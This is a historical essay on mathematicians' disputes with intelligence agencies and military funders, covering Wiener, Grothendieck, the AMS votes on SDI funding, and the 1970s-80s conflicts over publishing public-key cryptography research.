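# Mathematicians' disputes over intelligence agency work, and what they show about refusal by AI researchers

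## How mathematicians came to work for intelligence agencies, and how to judge a refusal

For eighty years mathematicians have argued about whether to work for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and some have refused. The argument centres on the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Both specialise in signals intelligence, which means intercepting and decoding communications to gather information, and both hire mathematicians because modern codes are mathematical. Since 2018 artificial intelligence researchers have had a similar argument with their own employers. Results in both fields are dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge has civilian uses and military or intelligence uses, and a researcher can rarely supply it for one use without the other.

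### What the agencies need mathematics for

The NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* lists foreign communications systems, radars and weapons systems as the agency's sources. Communications are the most relevant to mathematicians. In *Cryptology Goes Public*, the historian David Kahn (1979) divided the work on them into three methods: listening to unencrypted messages, studying which stations call each other and how often without needing to understand the messages (traffic analysis), and breaking codes (cryptanalysis).

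The Second World War made cryptanalysis a job for mathematicians. Marian Rejewski, a Polish mathematician, had worked out the wiring of the German Enigma cipher machine in 1932, and Britain later set Alan Turing and others to work on its wartime versions. Kahn writes that the Allied solutions let the Royal Navy steer convoys around U-boats. The Allies kept the solutions secret for nearly thirty years after the war. President Truman set up the NSA in 1952.

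A cipher is a recipe for scrambling a message, and a key is the secret number that determines how the recipe runs on a given occasion. Designers assume that the enemy knows the recipe, so secrecy has to depend on the key. If the key is 40 binary digits long, an attacker who tries every key faces about a trillion of them. Doubling the length to 80 digits squares that number, to about a trillion trillion. This is why, as Kahn argued, faster computers alone do not ensure that the codebreaker wins, because the codemaker can always lengthen the key with less computation than the attacker needs to search for it.

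So codebreakers use mathematics to look for shortcuts. A good cipher produces output that looks random, and a statistician looks for small departures from randomness. An algebraist may treat the cipher as a system of equations with the key as the unknown, and look for structure that makes the system easier to solve than it appears. Sometimes the analyst does not know the algorithm. An NSA mathematician described in an in-house article, which appears in The Intercept's *Snowden Archive*, working in a team of twelve who studied intercepted cipher to deduce what algorithm had produced it.

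Number theory came into cryptography separately, through public-key systems. With an ordinary cipher, both sides need the same key and must share it before they can talk securely. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University proposed in 1976, removes that step by splitting the key in two. The recipient publishes one half, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps the other half, the only one that can unlock it. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical way to do this using number theory, now known by their initials, RSA.

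A small example shows how RSA works. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 together with the number 3. To send the message 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and transmits the remainder, 31. The recipient holds a private number, 7. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message. Anyone who can split 33 back into 3 and 11 can work out the private 7. That is easy with 33, but real keys use products of more than six hundred digits.

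The security of RSA therefore depends on how hard it is to factor large numbers, a question that number theorists had spent centuries studying for its own sake. Other schemes depend on hard problems about elliptic curves, lattices and error-correcting codes, according to the Heilbronn Institute's *Statement on the Value of Pure Mathematics in Security* (2021). A number theorist who found an easy way to solve any of these problems would expose both bank customers and foreign ministries.

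### The forms and size of the tie

The most direct tie between mathematicians and intelligence agencies is employment. An undated NSA vacancy notice offers mathematicians $87,362 to $172,578 a year, depending on experience. New recruits spend three years in a training programme, working on live problems and moving every six months between offices of their choice. They must pass a background investigation and a polygraph test. In October 2013, Scientific American's *Mathematicians and Computer Scientists Shrug over the NSA Hacking* reported an estimate by Samuel Rankin, who ran the Washington office of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), that the agency hired 30 to 40 mathematicians a year. The NSA publishes no figure.

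The NSA starts recruiting mathematicians while they are still students. Each summer it invites 25 of the country's strongest mathematics undergraduates to its Director's Summer Program, according to its flier *Careers at the National Security Agency*. A writer in the agency's internal magazine, in *Cryptolog 126*, credited the first four summers, 1990 to 1993, with "surprisingly effective operational solutions" to very hard problems. The agency's head of human resources told Congress in 2002 that the sooner it met students, the better its chance of employing them, and added, "We are locked in with key professors," according to Bohannon's 2015 *Science* article, *Breach of Trust*. That article put the number of universities recruiters visit each year at a few dozen, while *After Snowden, NSA Faces Recruitment Challenge*, Brumfiel's report for American public radio, put it at hundreds. Recruiters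 also attend mathematicians' conferences, and Korman and Tong complained in *The NSA and the social responsibility of mathematicians* in 2016 that the AMS and its sister societies welcomed them there.

Established professors can work at the NSA temporarily. The agency's *Mathematical Sciences Program Sabbaticals* offers stays of 9 to 24 months, during which the NSA pays half the visitor's salary in term time and all of it in summer. Visitors and their immediate families must be American citizens. Visitors must also submit anything they want to publish outside the agency for clearance. After they leave, they must still do so for work directly related to their research there. This is a form of prepublication review, the practice of showing a paper to a government agency before publishing it so that the agency can ask for changes. As a result, in every dispute about the NSA, the mathematicians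 who know most about the work are the least free to discuss it.

Some mathematicians work for the NSA without being on its staff. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit corporation, runs three research centres for the agency, in Princeton, in La Jolla in California and in Bowie, Maryland, according to its *Center for Communications and Computing*. The Princeton centre dates from 1959 and La Jolla from 1989, and together they employ more than 70 mathematicians and computer scientists with doctorates, according to IDA's undated page *Wayne Raskind, Begins role as Director of CCR-P*. CCR La Jolla's notice for its *SCAMP Summer Research Program* describes how academic visitors and visitors from the NSA join them for ten weeks a year to work on a few difficult problems from cryptography and signals intelligence. In *NSA mathematicians* (2012), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who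 blogs as mathbabe, recalled that an NSA recruiter tracked her down after she won a prize in college and invited her to La Jolla. Because she had no clearance, everyone had to stop working while she was in the building, and they had scrubbed the whiteboards with cleaning spray because erasing them was not enough.

University grants are the most visible tie and financially the weakest. The NSA began its Mathematical Sciences Program in 1987 to pay for unclassified research in algebra, discrete mathematics, number theory, probability and statistics. According to OMB's *Mathematical Sciences Grants*, a federal catalogue entry, the programme's purposes include increasing mathematical talent "for the benefit of NSA and the nation". The AMS has run the panels that rank the proposals since the early 1990s, which later made the society itself a target of criticism. The programme offered more than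 $3.3 million in research grants in 2013. In 2014, according to NSA's *Grants for Research in the Mathematical Sciences* (2014), it received 304 research proposals and funded 45. Bohannon puts its 2015 budget at $4 million, about one per cent of the more than $400 million that mathematicians received from other federal agencies. Losing that money would have affected a few fields, such as number theory, but hardly mathematics as a whole. More recently the agency itself has cut back. The undated web page for NSA's *Mathematical Sciences Program* says that "for continuing budgetary reasons" the agency still cannot fund new standard grants or grants for young investigators, though it supports conferences.

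In Britain, much of the connection between mathematicians and intelligence work runs through the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research, which GCHQ and the University of Bristol founded in 2005. It now has hubs in Bristol, London and Manchester. Its postdoctoral fellows spend half their time on their own research, which they may publish, and half on classified problems. For posts starting in October 2026, the institute's *Heilbronn Research Fellowships* lists salaries of £46,982 to £53,753, including a £3,500 supplement for the unusual nature of the job. Only British nationals may apply. More than 200 mathematicians had been members by 2021, and the institute's *Academic Partnerships* reports that it funded over 100 doctoral students at 16 universities in the past five years. This arrangement reaches further into academic life than the American grants do, because a young number theorist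 in Britain may find that a good postdoctoral job requires spending half the time on classified work.

Nearly every account of these ties repeats that the NSA is the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States, and some say in the world. The claim comes from the NSA, which made it in 2012 on its *Technology Transfer* web page and still makes it in job advertisements. Federal staffing figures cannot settle whether it is true, because the NSA is among the few agencies that submit no data, according to OPM's *Data Source, Definitions, and Acknowledgements*.

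A rough check of the claim is still possible. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* lists about 2,400 jobs for mathematicians in 2024, half of them in the federal government. (The count excludes most professors, whom the bureau classes as teachers, and may exclude the NSA's staff too.) If the agency hires 30 to 40 mathematicians a year and they stay for twenty to thirty years, it employs between 600 and 1,200. No university department employs nearly that many, so the claim is probably true for the United States. Checking it worldwide would require figures from the Chinese and Russian services, and it is hard to see who could have them.

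### The law's reach beyond the agencies

Governments can also restrict mathematicians who have never worked for them, through export controls. These laws require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad or to foreigners. Under American rules, a lecturer who explains a listed technology to a foreign student in Ohio may have exported it to the student's home country. For decades the United States kept encryption on the same list as weapons, so describing a cipher could in principle require the same kind of licence as exporting a missile part. The rules exempt information that is already public, along with much basic university research. But the exemption for public information does not settle whether a researcher may make listed information public in the first place, and cryptographers and the government fought over this for a quarter of a century.

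### What a refusal can achieve

A refusal is a person's decision not to do, fund or assist a piece of work on grounds of conscience, whether or not they announce it. A boycott is a public, collective refusal that lasts until the organisation changes. Either may rest on a professional norm, a rule of conduct, written or unwritten, that members of a field expect one another to follow. Someone who only wants to avoid complicity succeeds by refusing, whatever the agency does next. But most people who refuse publicly hope to change something, so it is fair to ask whether they did.

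Refusals might have an effect in four ways. The most obvious is to deprive the employer of labour. Rankin estimates that one mathematician who turns the NSA down removes about three per cent of a year's intake, though the loss is smaller if the next candidate is nearly as good. A refusal can also damage the employer's standing, so that students hesitate or a learned society stops lending its name. It can change a rule or a law, usually by giving legislators, judges or managers a dispute to settle. And it can bring hidden facts into the open, because a person who refuses publicly has to give reasons, which reporters and colleagues then check. Depriving the employer of labour takes many people, or a few whom nobody can replace, but revealing hidden facts may take only one person who has seen the right document.

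To credit a refusal with any of these effects, one has to know what the person demanded, what then happened, and whether it would have happened anyway. The last is the hardest to know, as an early case shows. In 1929 Henry Stimson became US Secretary of State and closed the government's joint codebreaking office, on the ground that "Gentlemen do not read each other's mail." According to Kahn, he was apparently the only statesman who had ever refused to read other countries' messages. Stimson got the closure he wanted, but the War and Navy Departments kept their own codebreaking groups going. In the Second World War, by then Secretary of War, he gratefully read the Japanese diplomatic messages they supplied.

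Stimson was a cabinet minister who could close an office. A mathematician who refuses has far less power and usually leaves less of a record. Quiet refusals leave almost no record, since a graduate who never answers the recruiter's letter appears in no archive and the agencies do not publish how many offers candidates decline. The surviving cases lean towards well-known people who wrote open letters, many of them with secure university posts. Effects on rules and disclosures are easier to establish than effects on hiring because they leave statutes, court rulings and released documents. A case with no visible effect on an agency's workforce may have had one that only the agency could measure.

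## Norbert Wiener's refusal and the mathematicians' votes on military money, 1946 to 1988

### Wiener and the missile engineer

In 1946 a Boeing engineer working on guided missiles asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for a copy of a paper Wiener had written for a government research committee during the war. Wiener refused, and the Atlantic Monthly printed his reply in January 1947.

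In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, scholars could no longer assume that their custom of giving information to anyone who seriously asked was innocent. Spreading information about a weapon, he wrote, makes it practically certain that the weapon will be used, so a scientist who does not want to help bomb defenceless people has to choose whom to tell. He would not leave that choice to the government, because the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He also thought that continuing wartime secrecy in peacetime would strip scientists of all responsibility for their work. Wiener admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but he rejected a "censorship in which I do not participate."

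The weakest point of Wiener's argument is its premise that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and gave Americans no protection. Guided missiles can also shoot down bombers, and from 1954 the US Army placed such missiles around American cities. Anyone who thinks the threat of retaliation prevents wars would also dispute his premise.

Wiener did not expect his refusal to keep the paper from Boeing. The government owned it, and he called his protest "pro forma" because the engineer could get the material with enough effort. He gave up more by promising not to publish any future work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He circulated the letter so that other scientists could decide for themselves. Within three months James Fenwick, a columnist for the socialist weekly Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility"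 in *Pure Science* (Fenwick, 1947). He thought that Wiener's critics had lower moral standards but better logic.

According to Triclot, in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics*, Wiener's promise led him to leave computer science, where most of the money came from military or related agencies, and work on intelligent prostheses for disabled people. He also corresponded for years with Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, about the dangers of automated factories. The two considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists, but they never did.

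Wiener also changed his mind about withholding results. Wiener (1948), in *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, described the fast computing machine as an ideal central nervous system for automatic control, which applies to missiles as well as factories. Triclot writes that Wiener at first thought he could destroy his work or keep it to himself. Later he decided that others would soon reach the same results, perhaps with less concern for the consequences, and that it was better to give the computer as much publicity as possible. Despite his earlier refusal, Wiener was making the argument from replaceability, which holds that someone else will do the work anyway.

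Military work on missile guidance did not slow. The United States put its first intercontinental missile into service in 1959, and military agencies kept paying for much of American computing. Wiener's departure may even have made the field more military, since the people who stayed were willing to take the money. Triclot thinks these politics partly explain why, in the mid-1950s, artificial intelligence split from cybernetics, Wiener's science of control and communication in animals and machines.

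### Grothendieck and the five per cent

Wiener had no leverage over Boeing, but Alexander Grothendieck had a good deal over the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHES), a small research institute near Paris where he had been a professor since 1959. He was one of the most influential mathematicians of the century, and his work had made the institute famous. At the end of 1969 he discovered that the French defence ministry had been subsidising it for three years. The subsidy was small, about five per cent of operating funds according to Gualtieri (2026) in *Survivre et Vivre*.

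Grothendieck failed to persuade his colleagues to oppose the subsidy jointly. He obtained written assurances from the director and a spoken promise from the chairman of the board, but in 1970 the board voted to accept the ministry's money. That May he announced that he would leave and have no scientific dealings with the institute until it gave up military funds. Later that year, in Montreal, he helped found Survivre et Vivre, a group and journal that campaigned against the arms industry and ecological destruction. When French officials assumed in 1984 that he wanted to work at the institute again, he replied that the disagreements of 1970 persisted, according to *Chapter 15. Directeur de Recherche, 1984-1988*, part of a biography.

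Grothendieck was as hard to replace as any mathematician, and his demand that the institute give up military money would have cost it a twentieth of its running budget. He still lost, because the permanent professors disagreed about the money and the board faced only one resignation. A joint demand would have been much harder to vote down.

Objecting as a group did not guarantee success either. In August 1971 NATO paid for a summer school in mathematical logic in Cambridge, England, and many scientists objected to the funding on principle. The organisers would not distance themselves from NATO's aims, so the critics held a counter-conference, but the summer school went ahead. *Chapter 8. The Provocateur* of the same biography describes the episode.

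### The American Mathematical Society, from Vietnam to Star Wars

American mathematicians could act together through the AMS, but some members objected to discussing military questions there at all because they considered them political. The Vietnam War led to one such dispute. In 1969 and 1970 the society's Council discussed the case of Ed Dubinsky, a mathematician whom Tulane University had dismissed after protests against military training on its campus. In 1991, two members were still asking the Council to take up his case.

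Congress changed military funding more than the society did. The Mansfield amendment of 1969 ordered the military to fund only research directly related to its mission, and left other science to civilian agencies, chiefly the National Science Foundation (NSF). The remaining military money therefore had narrower purposes, and mathematicians complained about this in the 1980s.

The military share of all federal research and development money rose from about half in 1980 to 72 per cent in 1985, according to figures from the NSF's director cited in Thurston's *Military Funding in Mathematics* (1987). Mathematicians also had two new sources of military money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research of strategic interest, had started a $10 million mathematics programme. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear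 missiles, which critics called Star Wars, was spending about $1 million on mathematics and seemed likely to spend more.

Peace Magazine's *Mathematicians Challenge Military Funding* reported that in early 1986 a group that included several current and former AMS officers began drafting resolutions against this trend. William Thurston of Princeton, one of the leading geometers of his time, belonged to the group and had turned down military money for computing. He set out his case in the January 1987 issue of the *Notices*, the society's journal.

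### Thurston's case and the replies

Thurston accepted that the sums were trivial to the Pentagon, since all federal spending on mathematics research came to about one five-thousandth of the military budget, roughly the price of a single fighter plane. He inferred that the military was buying access to mathematicians' ways of thinking and the use of their good name rather than theorems, whereas many colleagues thought a grant merely moved a little money away from bombs. He quoted the head of SDI's university research office, who wanted to be able to tell Congress that someone at MIT had one of its grants because "it's really something to sell." Thurston likened grants to a small part of the military's advertising budget. If he was right, a mathematician who turns one down deprives the Pentagon of prestige, even though it hardly misses the labour.

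Thurston also feared that mathematics would come to depend on military money, as computer science had. In 1985 the top four computer science departments received an average of $31,000 per faculty member from the NSF and $279,000 from the Defense Department. Such a department, he wrote, is "in effect owned by the military." Some colleagues proposed that individuals could take DARPA's money while the profession opposed the programme. Thurston doubted that many grant-holders would speak out. A recent undersecretary of defence had said publicly that he would like to cut off scientists who criticised the Defense Department while taking its money.

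Part of his case concerned graduate students. If a department shares a military grant among all its students, those who object must take military money or leave. If it reserves the money for the grant-holder's own students, professors who refuse such grants have less to offer and attract fewer students. Many military grants also excluded foreigners. A professor who accepts a grant therefore makes refusal harder for everyone else in the department, which is a good reason not to treat the decision as purely private.

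Other objections were about quality, since military agencies often consulted fewer disinterested experts than the NSF did. An Army official had described the mission of the Army's mathematics programme as "shock, blast, and penetration". In a passage from the Notices quoted in the bulletin of Science for Peace, Thomas Love of Daemen College added that Star Wars would draw funds and mathematicians away from problems such as the spread of disease and the distribution of food.

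Some defenders of military money argued that voters and elected officials wanted a strong military, so scientists should go along. Thurston replied that contractors lobbied for these programmes and that the mathematical societies were themselves lobbying the Pentagon for more funds, so the societies could hardly claim to be obeying a decision they had helped to make. Many grant-holders said they would do the same research on NSF money. Thurston accepted that this might be true of individuals but denied that it was true of the field, because military priorities favoured some kinds of mathematics over others.

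The hardest argument for opponents of military funding to answer was that mathematicians needed the money. Ken Hoffman, who ran the societies' Washington office, compared mathematicians to the soldiers at Dunkirk, who could not wait on the beach for a better boat. The need was real. Dawson reported in *Math Society Copes With Change at 100* that federal support for pure mathematics had not kept up with inflation. More than one colleague had told Thurston that refusing military money was itself unethical. Thurston believed that Congress would pay for mathematics on its merits if mathematicians made the case honestly, but he had little evidence for this.

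### The referendum

The sponsors brought two motions to the society's business meeting in San Antonio in January 1987. The Science Policy Committee advised the Council not to let that meeting make a final decision, because the full membership had received no notice of the motions. The committee also offered a milder motion that the society "neither encourage nor actively facilitate" work on SDI. The Council voted 17 to 12 to send the milder motion back for revision, according to the American Mathematical Society's *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987). At the same meeting, the Council confirmed the NSA as a corporate member.

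In April the committee proposed a referendum and asked that the Notices publish the debate, which ran there for the rest of the year. The society later agreed to a mail vote of its 20,000 members, Shulman reported in *Math Society to Vote on Military Funds*, and by then it had added three motions to the original two.

The American Mathematical Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991) for March of that year contain the full text. Motion I began by stating that many scientists thought SDI could not work and was "dangerously destabilizing", and that universities and professional bodies that took part lent it "a spurious scientific legitimacy". The society would therefore "lend no support to the Star Wars program", and its representatives would not seek SDI research money or act as go-betweens for those who wanted it.

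Motion II expressed concern about "the large proportion of military funding of mathematics research". Such funding tended to go to narrow programmes and to avoid peer review, which might "skew and ultimately injure mathematics in the United States". The motion asked the society's representatives to work towards "increasing the fraction of non-military funding" and towards more research support overall. The other three motions appealed to the funding agencies.

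| Motion | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. No support for SDI | 4,034 (57.25%) | 2,293 (32.54%) | 719 (10.2%) |
| II. Raise the non-military share | 5,193 (73.67%) | 1,317 (18.68%) | 539 (7.65%) |
| III. Protect individual researchers against big projects | 6,278 (89.11%) | 298 (4.23%) | 469 (6.66%) |
| IV. Fund a balanced share of basic research | 6,355 (90.21%) | 304 (4.32%) | 385 (5.47%) |
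| V. Open calls for proposals and broad expert review | 6,192 (87.97%) | 257 (3.65%) | 590 (8.38%) |

Members returned 7,075 ballots, according to the American Mathematical Society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988). That is about 35 per cent of the membership, and nearly twice the usual turnout according to Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. Even so, only about a fifth of all members voted for Motion I and a quarter for Motion II. The society's president, George Mostow, took the result as a sign of widespread doubt that SDI could work as promised.

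Motion II drew more support than Motion I, but this does not show that members objected more strongly to military money in general than to Star Wars. Motion II also called for more money overall, which a mathematician with no scruples about the Pentagon could support. Neither motion called on members to give up grants. The headline on Shulman's report, which described the society as voting down military funding, overstated the text.

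Thurston's side did gain influence in the society. Members elected him a vice-president in 1987, according to the American Mathematical Society's *January 1988 Council Minutes* (1988). At the meeting that announced his election, the Council heard an objection from a member, Steven Weintraub, to the society's use of Arpanet, a military computer network. He withdrew it when he learned that the society used a civilian offshoot called Internet.

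### What the votes changed

In 1991 Thurston, Weintraub and Chandler Davis asked the Council to account for what the society had done. The executive director, William Jaco, and the former president William Browder responded that August in a report recorded in the American Mathematical Society's *Minutes of the Council* (1991). On Motion I, they reported that no officer or employee had sought SDI money or helped anyone to get it. But the Board on Mathematical Sciences, part of the National Research Council, had organized the meeting between mathematicians and SDI's research office that alarmed Thurston, and the society's vote did not bind that board. SDI lasted until 1993, when the Clinton administration dropped the name and cut back the plan after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

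The society had acted on Motion II by joining a coalition that pressed Congress to increase the NSF's budget. In spring 1990 it also joined other scientific societies in a campaign to move money from military projects into research as the Cold War ended. Two months later the Gulf crisis began and the campaign stalled. That autumn's budget agreement barred Congress from moving defence savings to civilian programmes for several years.

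The vote also had negative effects. Browder wrote that some of the Defense Department's own mathematics officers felt the society had rejected their work, and relations cooled noticeably. A substantial number of members, mostly applied mathematicians who also belonged to the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics, resigned from the AMS in protest. Senior NSF officials were baffled that mathematicians seemed to be turning away military help and expecting the NSF to support them alone.

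Neither Jaco nor Browder gave the military's share of federal mathematics money, which would show whether Motion II had worked. Before the vote it was roughly half, judging by Thurston's description of the military agencies' combined mathematics budget as comparable to that of the NSF's mathematics division. The Defense Department's contribution later fell. Korman and Tong cite Allyn Jackson's January 2000 Notices article under the title "Declining Mathematics Funding at the DoD".

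The end of the Cold War explains that decline better than the vote does. The vote gave the society no control over defence spending, and Browder pointed out that separate agencies and separate congressional committees set the military and civilian budgets. The members had asked for more funding overall, with a larger share from civilian sources, but when the Pentagon spends less on mathematics, the civilian share rises even if the NSF adds nothing and mathematicians have less money.

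## The fight over publishing cryptography, 1975 to 1984

Thurston wanted mathematicians to refuse the military's money. Ten years earlier, a few dozen cryptographers, most of them in American universities, had clashed with the NSA because they refused to keep silent about results they had reached without its help. They had not turned down jobs at the agency, and some sent it their papers.

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, expected businesses that sent valuable information between computers to need good ciphers, and he did not expect the government to supply them. In 1976 he and Whitfield Diffie published "New Directions in Cryptography", which proposed public-key cryptography. According to an internal agency history quoted in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), NSA officials accepted that the two had used no classified material but still regarded the technique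 as classified.

The agency had already asked Hellman to keep quiet about something else. He and Diffie were arguing that the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government was preparing for businesses and its own unclassified records, had too short a key at 56 bits. At a meeting in Menlo Park, California, in January 1976, two NSA men told him that he was wrong and that he would gravely harm national security if he went on saying it. Hellman took this to mean that he was right, as he told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in *Interview with Martin Hellman*. The NSA's history supports him. The agency had pressed IBM, which designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56, which made a search through every key 256 times shorter than with 64. Hellman and Diffie took their case to the newspapers, but the standard kept its short key.

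### Meyer's letter and the Cornell symposium

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the institute that it had been "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, which American arms regulations covered. He said that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. He did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues that carried Hellman's articles. "These modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect," he concluded. Meyer gave only his home address, but Deborah Shapley and Gina Kolata, reporters for Science, discovered that he worked for the NSA.

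Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were soon to present work on cryptography at an IEEE symposium on information theory at Cornell University. Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether they could go ahead. In his memo, Hellman granted that secrecy about ciphers had served the Allies well in the Second World War, but argued that businesses now needed protection that nobody had needed in the 1940s. He added that he had earlier tried to avoid encroaching on the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid.

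Schwartz found that the executive order on classified information and the Atomic Energy Act did not seem to cover unclassified research on ciphers. That left the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which on a broad reading could treat a public talk about an algorithm as an arms export. Schwartz doubted that a prosecution on that basis would survive a First Amendment challenge. He concluded that the group could lawfully publish, while noting that "at least one contrary view" existed, namely Meyer's. Hellman remembered the informal version of this advice as less comforting, because Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost.

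The symposium was three days away. Schwartz advised against letting the students speak, because they were not Stanford employees and the university might find it hard to justify paying their legal bills. A long court case would also hurt a new PhD more than a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to give their papers anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October 1977 they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them. The IEEE had decided to proceed despite the letter, and the government took no action against anyone, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), written for a panel of the National Academy of Sciences.

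The Senate's intelligence committee investigated and reported in April 1978 that Meyer had written on his own initiative, as a member of the IEEE, and that no NSA official had prompted him. This is plausible, since the agency could have written officially if it had wanted to frighten a professional society. But the recipients could not have known this at the time, and the letter affected the two students either way. The committee also concluded that the government had not harassed scientists in the field, though it thought the vague regulations discouraged creative work.

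### Export law

Meyer's reading of the regulations had some basis. The State Department's rules on arms exports, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covered even unclassified technical data about cryptographic devices, and a talk at an American conference that foreigners attended could count as an export. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), a legal study of the rules, gives the maximum penalty for a wilful violation as a $100,000 fine and two years in prison.

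A footnote to the exemption for published information made authors responsible for getting approval to publish. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations quoted a government contractor who pointed out that publishing could itself count as a violation.

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint, a ban that takes effect before publication, on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. American courts seldom allow such bans. The office thought that government review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards.

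The Justice Department did not release this opinion, so cryptographers could not use it. A House subcommittee made it public in February 1980. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become director of the NSA the month Meyer wrote his letter, testified that he thought the opinion was wrong and that it did not bind his agency. He said that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

That same month the State Department tried to calm researchers by explaining the rules. It said they did not cover general mathematics or basic theoretical research, or require anyone to submit a paper before publishing it, but did cover algorithms "purporting to have advanced cryptologic application". On the face of it, the rules therefore restricted export of the RSA cipher but not of the theorems about prime numbers on which it rests. By September the office in charge had issued no licences for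 cryptographic data that year and was not aware of any significant comment on its explanation. The government never tested the rules against an academic cryptographer in this period, and the argument resumed in the 1990s over software.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The government had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent commissioner had to order an inventor to keep the invention secret if the head of a defence agency thought disclosure would harm national security. About 4,100 such orders were in force at the start of 1978. Most covered inventions by the government or its contractors, who had already marked the applications as classified. Outsiders received few. In 1979 the patent office issued 43 orders on applications without that marking.

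George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in April 1978 for a cipher device he had developed partly with a National Science Foundation grant. If he described its principles to anyone but federal agents, he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, no time limit and no means of appeal.

Davida later testified to the House subcommittee that the order was badly suited to a university. He first heard of it by telephone while several students waiting to see him listened. The department's secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who had asked for it. He had to name for the government the people he had given the report to, which would bring his colleagues under the order, and he worried that he might have to prove he was not the source of a leak.

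Davida's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to the director of the NSF for help, but newspapers learned of the story before the director replied. In June the patent office sent Davida a one-paragraph document cancelling the order. Inman called the affair a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in the open literature and a middle manager had made the decision with no one able to challenge it.

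Inman himself approved another secrecy order that spring, on a cheap voice scrambler for radio and telephone that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle hoped to sell. His senior staff had disagreed about the order, and he believed that when in doubt he should err on the side of national security. Nicolai accused the NSA of trying to limit Americans' privacy, and the patent office lifted the order in October.

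The protests changed how the agency used this power. Inman set up a board of senior staff that had to agree before the NSA asked for a secrecy order, and the agency gave up 62 old orders in one year. By 1980 it had seven left, six of them on inventions from the 1930s.

But secrecy orders could not have stopped Hellman. Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent, an order would not have been considered. He thought an inventor who applies for a patent intends to share the idea only for profit. Davida answered that most of any profit would have gone to his university to pay for more research. Either way, the law applied only to people who asked the government for something, in this case a patent.

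### Research grants

Many academics also relied on government funding. In June 1975 a researcher with ties to the NSA told Fred Weingarten, a programme officer at the NSF, that only the NSA had legal authority to fund cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field while he checked. Six days later the NSF's lawyers told him that they could find no law giving the NSA that authority, and that the NSA's lawyers did not know of one either.

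In April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave them control of all cryptographic work. He told them that his lawyers had found no such directive, and they dropped the subject, remarking only that they would have to get a law passed. Weingarten agreed to send them grant proposals for comment but would not accept secret reviews that advised against a project without giving reasons. He noted privately that the decision to give the NSA such a large civilian responsibility belonged at higher levels than "peanuts like me". Three weeks later Corry thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants. Weingarten's superior, John Pasta, told his own management that he had made no such agreement.

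Pierce concluded from this correspondence that the NSA had "acquired control" of the NSF's funding of cryptography. The letters do not support that conclusion, since the NSF kept the right to decide, and the early reviews were not effective censorship. The NSA's reviewers had approved the grant that Ronald Rivest of MIT later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, his proposal was so general that they "did not spot the threat".

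In August 1980, Bruce Barnes of the NSF phoned Leonard Adleman, one of Rivest's partners in RSA, and told him that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. Adleman asked why, and Barnes said it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman phoned and said the NSA wanted to fund the work itself. "In the present climate, I would not accept funds from the NSA," Adleman told Science. He wondered whether the agency would cut him off if it wanted to classify his results and he refused, and he called the arrangement a "very frightening collusion between agencies".

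Inman told Science that proposals by Adleman and Rivest had looked like good ones to start a grants programme with. But he gave a different reason in his letters to the NSF. Wallerstein reports that the NSA had decided the probable results of both projects would seriously harm national security if the researchers published them openly. Adleman's fear of classification was therefore reasonable, because an agency that believed this was unlikely to pay for the work and then let him publish it.

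Adleman's refusal is the only one in this dispute that resembles those of Wiener and Thurston, because he turned down the NSA's money. He could do this because the NSF could fund him instead, and newspapers were watching the NSF. In December 1980 the NSF approved his grant on the condition that he report any results that might need classifying and give the government up to sixty days to review them before publication. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT and the NSF agreed on softer terms, and Rivest got his money in September 1981, more than a year after the dispute began.

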